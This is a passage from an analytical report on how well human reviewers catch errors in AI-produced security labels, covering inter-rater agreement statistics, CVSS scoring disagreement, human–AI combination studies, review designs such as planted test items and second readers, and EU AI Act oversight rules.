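When the model returned no further options, one tester stopped. Another asked it to search more widely, and the model then found a way into the internal network. An expert who checks only the submitted findings would not learn that a search had ended too early. Two cases prove little, though, and the first tester may have had no way forward.

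The load also occurs outside experiments. Stenberg (2026), who maintains the widely used open-source data transfer program curl, wrote in *The pressure* in May that the project was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg estimated that each report takes hours to days to assess.

Most of these reports now describe real problems but are often wrong about whether those problems affect security. In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs and one had the problem backwards. About 43% of curl's other reports in 2026 described ordinary bugs.

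The maintainers' overrides also lowered the ratings, and most were probably right because the maintainers know the code well. But part of the difference comes from a change in their own standard. Under pressure from the reports, curl openly began to require more before calling something even a minor vulnerability. A team with a long review queue could gradually raise its standard for "critical" in the same way without deciding to. Only weeks earlier, the same scanner had found one of curl's worst flaws in years, and a reviewer who had learned to expect trivial reports from it would have been badly prepared for that one.

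### What practitioners fear

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026, including analysts, engineers and managers, and asked them to rate five risks of using language models. In almost all the interviews, participants rated over-reliance highest, ahead of invented content, because it could let an attack through unnoticed. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

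The interviewees blamed people and working conditions more than the technology for over-reliance on the model. They mentioned inexperience, time pressure, exhaustion, explanations that sound convincing even when they are wrong, and a weaker sense of responsibility when a machine shares the decision. One manager said that when a tool works well, somebody could skip one review, then another, until the model makes most of the decisions without anyone noticing. A few interviewees admitted they did not always check the output. The ratings show what practitioners worry about, not how often over-reliance happens, because they are opinions and the interviewers themselves put over-reliance on the list.

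Most analysts wanted models to err toward false alarms and leave the final decision to a person. The university's Companion was close to this design, and when its analysts corrected a verdict, they nearly always made it less serious.

Some interviewees also argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, although people often say junior staff benefit most from its help. The university avoided this problem by giving access only to experienced analysts, so its results are weak evidence of how novices would have done.

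Banstola and colleagues think their observations reduce the concern about overtrust, since analysts changed verdicts and caught mistakes. But late in the study, the analyst who had handled the most tickets told them, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The analyst may have been justifiably confident in a tool that had proved useful, or may have been starting to form the habit the manager described. The researchers would need independently checked tickets to tell which.

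## How far experts agree, and whether the combination beats either alone

A second opinion on the university's tickets would be a useful check only if experts usually agree when they judge the same item separately. If they don't, some of a model's "errors" are differences of opinion, and a reviewer who overrides the model may only be replacing one defensible answer with another.

### Agreement beyond chance

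Suppose two experts each label 200 of 10,000 assets critical, and their labels match on 97% of the inventory. They disagree on the other 300 assets, half of which only the first expert called critical and half only the second. They agree on 50 critical assets, so each would reject three quarters of the other's list.

Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, exposes this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

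Here p_o is the observed agreement. The expected agreement, p_e, is what two raters would reach if they handed out labels at random but used each label as often as they really did. In the example, both would say "critical" with probability 0.02 × 0.02 and "ordinary" with probability 0.98 × 0.98, so

p_e = 0.0004 + 0.9604 = 0.9608

κ = (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.23

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the experts had each called half the assets critical and still agreed on 97%, kappa would be 0.94. Like precision, kappa depends heavily on prevalence, so comparing values from two inventories with different shares of critical assets is risky.

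Some researchers prefer Gwet's coefficient, which is less sensitive to skewed labels. With two labels, it puts chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of "critical" labels. For the same two experts, chance agreement is 0.0392 and the coefficient is 0.97. Gwet's coefficient mostly reflects the 9,650 assets that both experts called ordinary, while kappa is sensitive to the few called critical. A team worried about missing critical assets would also benefit from looking at the counts. At least one expert called 350 assets critical, and both experts agreed on 50 of those.

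### One flaw, several scores

There is much more evidence on how far experts agree about the severity of software vulnerabilities than about the importance of assets. Most of it concerns CVSS scores, which depend on the answers to eight questions about each flaw.

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, had 196 CVSS users score common types of flaw. They scored three of the eight questions inconsistently: how close an attacker must get, whether a victim has to take part, and whether the damage crosses a security boundary. The last is the "scope" question that all eight models in Feng and colleagues' study got wrong in the Microsoft Word example, so people and models have trouble with the same rule.

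Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of those people gave a different severity rating. The study was designed to give each person four flaws. If the 68% includes anyone who changed at least one rating, and changes were independent, about a quarter of the individual ratings changed.

The researchers chose flaws on which they expected trouble, so everyday scoring is probably steadier. Even so, the wording of the questions seemed to matter more than who answered them. Work experience and knowledge of the CVSS documents had less to do with correct answers than the properties of CVSS itself. (30% of the participants had never read the documents.)

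In a pilot survey, experienced users said that several other questions depended too much on context. One complained that it was "unclear which exact data gets endangered". The researchers therefore concentrated on questions that need little context, but people were inconsistent even on those. An asset's importance depends almost entirely on context, which suggests that outsiders would agree on it even less. An organization's own staff have an advantage if they know the asset.

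Organizations also score the same vulnerability differently. Many vulnerabilities get a score from both the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and the body that published them, often the software's vendor. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, analysed 43,997 vulnerabilities with both scores and found that the two differed for 26,931 (61%). For 73% of the publishers, at least one of the eight answers differed from the NVD's for the median vulnerability.

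Disagreement seems to have fallen since. On a looser measure, the share of publishers with such a median dropped from 48% to 16% for vulnerabilities published after January 2025. That measure treats a missing NVD score as agreement, so it would also fall if the NVD scored fewer vulnerabilities itself. Better descriptions are another likely cause, since the share with ten words or fewer fell from over 20% to 2.4%.

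A single organization can also contradict itself. Zhang and colleagues found 159 groups of Microsoft vulnerabilities in which the description, type of weakness and product were identical. Microsoft's ratings differed within 75 groups and the NVD's within 62. Microsoft may know of differences that its descriptions leave out. The NVD's analysts work mainly from public information, so more of their variation probably comes from inconsistent judgement.

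### Different scores that are both right

Zhang and colleagues asked the NVD, six publishers and seven other experts why scores diverge. The respondents attributed some differences to mistakes or to descriptions with too little detail to score. In other cases both scores were right. For example, a company that distributes Linux may rate a flaw as less severe than the original developers do because its version turns on an extra protection by default. Inventories have the same problem, since the same server program can be vital in one network and expendable in another.

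Agreement can mislead too. In 2019, researchers disclosed a flaw in runC, a program that runs software in isolated containers. SUSE and Red Hat published the same description of it and both rated the attack as complex. The NVD and Canonical used a different description and both rated it as simple. Each pair's agreement may owe more to the shared text than to separate analysis. For the privileges an attacker needs, three of the four answered "none" and SUSE answered "low". Two analysts who had carried out the attack answered "high", because it requires administrator rights inside the container. If they are right, all four organizations were wrong, and a kappa calculated from the published scores would have counted most of their wrong answers as agreement.

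The choice of reference labels affects a model's measured accuracy. Zhang and colleagues retrained an older program that predicts CVSS answers from descriptions and tested it separately on each publisher's scores. Its accuracy was about 40% below the originally reported figure on one publisher's answers about whether an attack requires a victim to take part. Much of that drop reflects a different scoring convention. A security team that measures its model against another organization's labels can mistake such differences for model errors.

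### When experts agree closely

Agreement was much closer in *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), which covered threats to a payment protocol for AI shopping agents. One rater first placed each threat in a severity band, such as "medium" or "high". Eight people from universities and industry then rated 15 threats each, and their answers led to the same band as the first rater's in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%).

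The raters worked under favourable conditions. They all practised on two examples first, and the questionnaire specified the system design in which to judge each threat. They gave 21 short answers per threat, and the researchers calculated the score and band from those. Unal and Celiktas also gave their analysts and models a shared form. But CVSS is a shared form too, so a form alone doesn't guarantee agreement.

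Wide bands help a great deal. "Medium" runs from 4.0 to 6.9. Ten of the 21 answers are factors worth 0, 0.5 or 1, and moving one of them by half a point changes the final score by

0.5 / 2 × 0.97 = 0.24

A threat scored 5.5 would stay "medium" until about six such differences added up in the same direction, so two raters could disagree on many answers and still place it in the same band.

Agreement was probably high, but 25 threats are too few to estimate it precisely. Gwet's coefficient, with partial credit for neighbouring bands, was 0.98, but it was also 0.97 for the two experts who agreed on only 50 critical assets. Krippendorff's alpha, which is closer to kappa, was 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.98.

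Raters also need to be judging the same thing to agree reliably. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson et al., 2025) compared four scoring systems on 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities and found very little agreement. The systems measure different things, including technical severity, the chance of an attack within 30 days and how urgently to respond. Inventory reviewers who understand "critical" differently will disagree for the same reason, even if they are experts.

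A team can therefore improve agreement by defining "critical", giving every rater the same facts and having raters practise on shared examples. Using fewer, broader classes can also increase agreement, but partly by hiding differences. For example, two experts who would score a server 0.65 and 0.9 could both label it "high".

### Nine ways to check 3,600 statements

Erlemann and colleagues adapted their review design from *Knowledge graph validation by integrating LLMs and human-in-the-loop* (Tsaneva, Dessì and colleagues, 2025), which compares people, models and mixtures of the two at checking the same knowledge graph. The graph contains 41 million statements that software extracted from computer science papers, such as "support vector machine outperforms decision tree".

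The graph's existing pipeline has two automatic checks. A classifier filters statements that few papers support, and rules remove combinations that make no sense, such as a dataset that "uses" a method. The classifier makes many mistakes, since 34% of the statements it removed were correct and 35% of those it kept were incorrect.

The test set had 3,600 statements. The pipeline had accepted half of them, and the other half were either statements it had rejected or random combinations. Three senior researchers labelled each statement true or false, and the majority vote determined the final label.

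Tsaneva and colleagues tried nine workflows. In three, people worked without a language model and checked every statement, only the accepted ones, or only the accepted ones with thin support. Three combined people with a model. In one, people checked the thinly supported statements and the model checked the rest. In the other two, a person stepped in when the model contradicted the pipeline, either on any thinly supported statement or only on those the classifier had rejected. The last three used no people, and the model made the final decision on some or all of the statements.

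Tsaneva and colleagues used three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the models 100 statements at a time, without supporting papers, and took a majority vote over three runs.

The first experiment simulated human reviewers by picking one of the three senior researchers' labels at random for each statement. The second used real reviewers on 600 of the statements. The table gives the main results, with Claude as the model. Precision and recall refer to statements accepted as true. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

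| Who decides | Human checks per 3,600 | Simulated experts: precision / recall | Real reviewers: precision / recall | Errors in the 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing pipeline | 0 | 75% / 79% | 73% / 77% | about 145 |
| People only | 3,600 | 88% / 87% | 77% / 55% (estimate) | about 175 |
| People check what the pipeline accepts | 1,800 | 93% / 71% | 81% / 42% | about 195 |
| People settle disputes between pipeline and model | 444 | 78% / 86% | 75% / 83% | about 125 |
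| Model settles those disputes itself | 0 | 74% / 87% | 74% / 85% | about 125 |
| Model only | 0 | 61% / 85% | 61% / 81% | about 200 |

(For the rows without people, the two experiments differ only in the sample.)

Simulated experts working alone had the highest F1 score, at 87%. Having them review only the disputes came second, at 82%, but took an eighth of the work, which supports using the disagreement trigger.

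The choice of disputes to review also determined which type of error decreased. When people reviewed only disputes over statements the classifier had rejected, recall rose from 79% to 87% and precision stayed at 75%, with 324 human checks. An inventory team worried mainly about missing critical assets could do the same by having a second model recheck only the assets labeled "ordinary" and sending a person the ones it labels differently.

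The same results show how uncertain the reference labels were. One senior researcher, picked at random, differed from the majority on about 12% of the statements. This could happen only when the vote was two to one, and then the chance of picking the dissenter was one in three. The experts must therefore have split on about 35% of the statements, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.5. A model that disagreed with the majority on one of these statements often agreed with a senior researcher.

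### Why real reviewers did so much worse

Four advanced doctoral researchers replaced the simulated experts. They could open the source papers and consult each other when in doubt. Their labels alone scored an estimated 77% for precision and 55% for recall, compared with 88% and 87% in the simulation. The researchers' scores are estimates because they labelled only the 333 of 600 statements that the other workflows required, and those were not a random sample.

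The simulation had a built-in advantage because it compared a researcher's label with a majority vote that included that label. If three people labelled statements by tossing coins, each would match the majority 75% of the time, while a fourth coin-tosser would match it only 50% of the time. The effect is smaller for competent raters but still large. If three experts are each right 80% of the time, independently, each matches their majority vote 84% of the time, compared with 74% for an equally skilled outsider.

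That probably does not explain the whole gap. Tsaneva and colleagues point to the difference between senior and junior researchers, and the juniors also seem to have applied a stricter standard. This is clearest in the juniors' review of the 300 statements that the pipeline had accepted, of which about 219 were true and 81 false according to the reference. Judging by the scores, the juniors removed about 53 of the false statements (65%) and about 100 of the true ones (45%). The corresponding rates for the simulated experts are 80% and 10%.

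These reviewers changed right answers to wrong ones at more than ten times the 4% rate in the worked example for the review queue. Automation bias is unlikely to be the reason, because their spreadsheet showed each statement and its sources but no model's verdict. Many of the disputed statements have no clear answer. For example, whether natural language processing "uses" word segmentation depends on how strictly one reads "uses". Reviewers should do far better on a link such as "this server uses this certificate", which can be tested. Business weights leave more room for interpretation, so the poor results for this graph may apply more to them.

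The last column of the table shows that adding a model to the pipeline cut the errors from about 145 to 125, but having people rather than the model settle the disputes left the total unchanged. The reviewers were evidently right about as often as Claude on the statements they saw. Their work also made no difference to the F1 score with GPT-4o, and it added one point with Llama. Tsaneva and colleagues conclude that the hybrid approach works best overall, but almost all of the benefit from human review occurred in the simulation.

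They also suggest that people can skip statements on which the automatic checks agree. The results give little support for this in a security setting. After the simulated experts settled 444 disputes, about 650 of the 3,600 statements still had the wrong label, so most of the remaining errors were probably on statements they had not reviewed. Some of these statements entered the graph without the model assessing them, because several papers supported them.

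Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, especially if given the source papers. Reviewers would then also have to make fewer mistakes, or their decisions on disputes would start to make the results worse.

### Whether a pair beats its better member

This pattern is common outside knowledge graphs. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. A follow-up in October, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covered 420 papers on generative AI.

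Both studies use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. A positive value means the combination did better.

| The pair compared with | 2024 study (95% interval) | 2026 study (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
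| The better, where that was the human | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) | – |
| The better, where that was the AI | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | – |

AI usually helps people, but a person who has the final say over a stronger AI usually makes its results worse. More than 95% of the systems in the 2024 study gave the human the final decision, as a hybrid loop does. The losses came from tasks with a fixed set of answers (−0.27), and labelling assets is such a task. In tasks such as writing, the human and AI together did slightly better than either alone (+0.19), though that could be chance.

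Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from one experiment. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. When classifying bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still less often than the AI alone.

Both tasks had room for a better result. If the errors of people and AI were unrelated, at least one of them would have classified 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews correctly. With the birds, people achieved most of the possible improvement because they could often tell when to trust the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when the AI is wrong about it.

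The averages may not hold in a given case, because results vary enormously between experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 study found no overall effect when limited to experiments from 2022 and 2023. The newer study does find a loss, but only 171 of its 1,955 results include the AI working alone. AI agents also did its searching and data extraction, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage.

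Other recent evidence is mixed. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) studied 667 users and found that people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. The most successful users questioned the model and checked its answers, which involves more than confirming or rejecting a label. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians using a language model did not always do better than the model alone.

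Experiments may also underrate people by giving them no chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 study and found only ten in which participants were told the right answer after each case. When the AI explained itself but participants got no such feedback, the human–AI pair did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better (+0.30), but the interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. No study had varied the feedback deliberately, so other differences between the experiments may explain the results. Inventory reviewers rarely get such feedback.

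Whether the model or the staff are more accurate about an inventory depends on the question. A current model can probably answer questions about encryption algorithms better than most reviewers, but staff are more likely to know what a particular server is for. Overall accuracy figures for the model and the staff would not show this difference.

A person and a model can divide the work instead of having the person re-judge the model's answer. The 2024 study found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, too few for a firm result (+0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87). In the 2026 study, some division of labour was correlated with better results, which again doesn't show that it caused them. For a database of unknown importance, the owner could state whether it holds live customer data, and software could derive the weight from that.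 The owner would then supply a fact the model lacks, which is easier to get right than judging whether 0.3 is a reasonable weight.

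## Review procedures that help people catch errors

When nobody can supply the missing fact, a person still has to judge the model's proposed label. A team can change how that person works, but most changes make the review take longer. For scale, the review queue from the invented inventory has 674 labels, of which 299 are wrong. At one minute per label, a reviewer needs about 11 hours to go through the queue once.

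### Warnings on individual cases

After their 2025 trial with planted errors, Qazi and colleagues tested a warning system. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026), 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases.

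The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give the physicians realistic expectations. The second was an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, based on the mean across three language models from different families. Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored diagnostic reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher for physicians with the cues (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

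The benchmark figure is the same for every case, so it can change how much a physician trusts the recommendations in general, but only the traffic light can indicate which one is wrong. One group received both cues and the other received neither, so the trial cannot separate their effects. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, the gain on those cases was about 15 points.

The traffic light probably also did better in the trial because the researchers had planted the errors, which the three warning models had no particular reason to share. But when a model mislabels a server because its name contains "test", other models that read the same name may well make the same mistake and show a green light. The reviewer then sees four models agree and has even less reason to check the label.

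A warning can still be worthwhile if some errors are shared. Suppose that reviewers catch 45.5% of wrong labels without a light, like the very experienced mammogram readers, and assume that they catch 80% under a red light and 20% under a green one. If a third of the wrong labels get a green light, the overall catch rate is

2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 20% = 60%

The light would lower the overall catch rate only if it showed green for more than about 57% of the wrong labels. Even when it raises the overall rate, reviewers catch fewer of the errors that the models share than they would without it. A routing rule based on disagreement between models also fails to send these errors to review.

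Averaging the warning models' ratings can hide a useful disagreement. If two models rate a label 90% likely to be right and the third rates it 20%, the mean is 67%, which looks like mild doubt. Showing the lowest rating would make the disagreement visible but cause more false warnings. A team can also give one of the models different evidence, such as the list of services that depend on the server, so that it is less likely to repeat a mistake caused by the server's name.

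Reviewers can look at a traffic light in a second or two, but acting on it takes most of the added time. If the light is red for two thirds of the wrong labels in the queue and a tenth of the right ones, reviewers have about 237 warnings to investigate. At five extra minutes each, that adds almost 20 hours to the original 11.

### Judging before seeing the model's answer

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to make reviewers think before they can accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the approach to medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a requirement to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

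In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), the best-known test with AI advice, Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI. They tried three forms of cognitive forcing. Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These groups followed wrong recommendations less often than people who simply saw a recommendation with an explanation.

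The participants disliked the designs that worked best. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, also benefited more than others. A security team can't count on all its reviewers having that trait, and reviewers who find a procedure annoying may try to get around it, for instance by entering "ordinary" every time to get to the model's answer.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found a further drawback in a test with 19 veterinary radiologists, who read X-ray images with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first therefore did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

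In the invented inventory, judging first could reduce total errors but increase the number of missed critical assets. Suppose it raises the share of wrong labels that reviewers correct from 80% to 95%, but also raises the share of correct labels that they change to wrong ones from 4% to 6%. Total errors after review would fall from 90 to about 52, but missed critical assets would rise from 23 to 26, because reviewers would downgrade more of the 180 critical assets that the model had labelled correctly.

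The radiologists who answered first took no longer than the others. Asset reviewers probably would, because they can skip most of the investigation when they only confirm or reject a label, whereas a radiologist has to examine the image either way. If labelling an asset from scratch takes three minutes, the queue takes 34 hours instead of 11. Asking reviewers one factual question before revealing the label, such as how many other systems depend on the server, would take less time.

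The routing rule can also reveal the model's answer. If the screen shows that an asset was queued for its high business weight, the reviewer already knows that the model rated it critical. The software has to hide the reason for routing until the reviewer has answered.

Recording a reviewer's first answer before they see the model's also lets the team measure how the model's answer changes people's minds. A reviewer who often switches from a right label to a wrong one after seeing the model's answer is showing automation bias. If the reviewer's first answer was already wrong, they more likely lack knowledge about the asset, and slowing them down will not fix that.

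### Explanations and evidence

People often accept a wrong AI answer as readily with an explanation as without one. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) attribute this to people weighing the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. When checking with the explanation took about as much effort as solving the maze, people had little reason to use it. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

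The same reasoning can be put into a rough rule for a review queue. A check is worth making if

chance that the label is wrong × value of finding the error > time the check takes

If finding an error is worth an hour of the reviewer's time, checking an "ordinary" label is worthwhile only if it takes less than a minute and a half, because 2.5% of the 200 "ordinary" labels in the queue are wrong. Checking a "critical" label is worth up to 37 minutes, because 62% of those are wrong. An explanation that cuts a check from five minutes to one therefore matters most for "ordinary" labels, where it can make the check worthwhile. The value of finding an error also differs between labels. A team that considers finding a missed critical asset worth ten hours should be willing to spend up to 15 minutes checking each "ordinary" label.

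Many products offer a paragraph of reasons written by a language model. *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested such explanations on two tasks: predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. An ordinary statistical model made the recommendations and was right 76% of the time on incomes and 62% on reoffending. GPT-4 then wrote a short analysis of how each fact about the person might have contributed to the recommendation. Some participants saw all the analyses at once, and others saw them one at a time and had to agree or disagree with each. Neither group's decisions were significantly more accurate than those of people who saw only the recommendation.

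The way GPT-4 produced the analyses may explain this. The researchers asked it how the facts could support the recommendation, so it argued for wrong recommendations as well as right ones, and it had no access to the statistical model's reasoning. They also told it that the study aimed to increase trust in AI advice. A language model asked to justify the label "ordinary" can likewise find reasons in almost any asset profile. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the related concern that fluent text conveys more confidence than the answer deserves, though it found no study that tested this directly.

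In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used an algorithm to choose which analyses to show. The algorithm had learned from earlier participants how each kind of analysis affected decisions, and it picked the analyses most likely to lead to a correct decision. People who saw this selection made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong recommendations, although they read fewer analyses. The result is promising, but a security team would need many recorded decisions on assets whose correct labels are known to train such an algorithm, and few teams have them.

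Unselected analyses also take time to read. The published example for the income task is about 40 words long, so reading seven of that length takes over a minute. Doing this for the whole queue would more than double the 11 hours, with no significant improvement in accuracy if the result carries over.

Reviewers' time is better spent on source evidence when it lets them test the claim directly. The university's security analysts used their AI assistant far more once it attached screenshots of its lookups. For a server labelled "ordinary", the most useful evidence would be something that could prove the label wrong, such as a list of the systems that log in through it. A link to the record that contains the word "test" would be just as genuine, but it would show the model's mistake only to a reviewer who already suspected the name.

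### Planted test items

A team can tell whether these procedures help reviewers catch more errors only if it knows which labels are wrong. Airports solve a similar problem with threat image projection, in which software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The software then tells the screener about the artificial threat, whether they reported it or missed it. Real threats are far too rare to measure a screener's detection rate, but artificial ones make it possible within months.

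A security team could do the same with labels. It would take assets whose correct labels it knows, give some of them a wrong label, and mix them into the queue. The share that a reviewer corrects is an estimate of that reviewer's catch rate, with a 95% margin of roughly

1.96 × √(c × (1 − c) / n)

where c is the catch rate and n the number of planted errors. For a reviewer who catches 80%, 50 planted errors give a margin of 11 points, and 200 give a margin of 5.5. At a minute each, 50 test items cost a reviewer less than an hour, though someone also has to prepare them.

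The queue also needs planted labels that are correct, to measure how often reviewers wrongly change them. This takes many more items. In the invented inventory, reviewing the queue reduced the number of missed critical assets only if reviewers wrongly changed less than 2.2% of the correct labels on critical assets. To show that a reviewer with a true rate of 4% is above that limit, a team would need about 450 correct "critical" labels, more than twice the number of critical assets in the inventory. The team would have to pool results from several reviewers or collect them over a long period.

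Planted errors also have to include both harmless events labeled as attacks and real attacks labeled as benign. The university's analysts never changed a benign verdict. Planting a few real attacks with a "benign" verdict would have shown whether the analysts were still questioning such verdicts.

Planting errors to test reviewers changes how they review. If a queue of 200 labels contains five errors and the team adds 20 wrong labels, the error rate rises from 2.5% to 11%, and reviewers will probably look harder because errors are more common. The extra care is welcome, but the measured catch rate would then overestimate the rate for a queue without planted errors. In a 2007 follow-up to their work on how often people miss rare targets, Wolfe and colleagues found that brief retraining with common targets and full feedback helped searchers keep a suitable standard when targets became rare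 again. Short bursts of planted errors might do the same for label reviewers, though nobody seems to have published such a test.

The model's past mistakes make better planted errors than randomly swapped labels. Many random swaps will be absurd, such as a payroll database marked as a test machine. Reviewers will catch more of these than of the model's own mistakes, so the catch rate will overstate how well they catch real errors. The team also needs cases on which experts agree, so it will learn little about how reviewers handle borderline assets. After the test, the software must restore the correct labels so that no planted errors stay in the inventory.

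### A second reader

Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. Whether a second reader helps with asset labels depends on what happens when the two disagree. The table compares several rules on the queue of 674. It assumes that each reader corrects 80% of wrong labels and wrongly changes 4% of right ones, and that the readers err independently. "Downgrade" means changing a label from "critical" to "ordinary". Without review, the inventory has 314 errors and 20 missed critical assets.

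| Rule | Labels read | Errors after review | Missed critical assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 674 | 90 | 23 |
| Two readers, and either can change a label | 1,348 | 56 | 29 |
| Two readers, and both must agree to change it | 1,348 | 123 | 17 |
| Two readers, and a third settles disagreements | about 1,470 | 48 | 16 |
| One reader, and a second must confirm each downgrade | about 920 | 130 | 16 |

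If either reader can change a label, the readers correct more errors but also wrongly change the labels of more critical assets. Having a third person settle disagreements gives the best result on both counts but takes more than twice as long as a single reading. A team that cares mainly about missed critical assets can get almost the same protection by having a second person confirm only the downgrades. This adds about a third to the reading time, or four hours, and leaves more false alarms in the inventory.

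These figures assume that readers make errors independently, but two readers can share errors just as two models can. If each misses 20% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, the second reader catches 80% of what the first missed. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the second reader catches only 40%. If wrong downgrades were correlated to the same degree, having a second person confirm each downgrade would leave about 20 missed critical assets, the same as with no review.

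Two reviewers who read the same incomplete profile and see the same model answer are likely to make many of the same mistakes. A second reviewer helps most when they know something the first does not, so an asset's owner and a security analyst are a better pair than two analysts from the same shift. The second reviewer should judge the asset without seeing the first reviewer's decision, and preferably without seeing the model's. If the second reviewer receives only proposed downgrades, they can guess what was proposed, so the team has to mix in some labels that the first reviewer left unchanged.

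### What EU law asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 27, 2026. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names.

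Awareness is a modest requirement, and in the 2025 trial, planted errors still misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The article also requires oversight measures that match the system's risks and autonomy, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

The EU AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

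Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply yet. The Act's high-risk rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had come out by then.

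Most tools that label security inventories will probably fall outside Article 14 even then. The closest category is critical infrastructure. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists three conditions for it from the European Commission's draft guidelines. The tool must be a safety component, it must serve the operation of digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and a government must have designated its user as a critical entity. A safety component directly protects people or property from physical harm. Recital 55 of the Act excludes components that serve only cybersecurity (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55*).

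The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives an example similar to an inventory tool. A system that monitors an energy grid's networks for intruders is not high-risk if it serves only cybersecurity and operates independently of the equipment that controls the grid, whereas a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load or shutdown is high-risk. An inventory tool could therefore lose its exemption if a power company also used its criticality labels to decide which equipment to shut down first. The Commission published the guidelines as a draft in May, so this distinction could change.

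Measuring reviewers might fall under a different part of the law. The European Commission's *AI Act* includes AI tools for managing workers among the high-risk uses. A program that only counts how many planted errors each reviewer catches would hardly qualify, but an AI system that used those records to evaluate staff might.

Organizations that supply or use any AI system, including AI inventory tools, already have a milder duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Since July 2026, the law has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

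## Auditing accepted labels and reusing corrections

To estimate how many auto-accepted labels are wrong, a team has to pick some of these items at random and have somebody check them. Reviewers don't otherwise see these items, so a better review procedure cannot correct them, and planted test items measure only the reviewers' performance. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (Zhang, Huang and Jin, 2026) describes the errors in such labels as "fundamentally unobserved". Routing signals cannot reveal the errors, because items are auto-accepted when those signals show no reason for doubt. Incidents and complaints from asset owners expose some wrong labels, but often late and mostly on assets that people already watch.

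### What a clean sample proves

An audit of a good model will often find no errors at all, and how much that proves depends on the size of the sample. If a share p of the accepted labels is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen labels are all right is

(1 − p)^n

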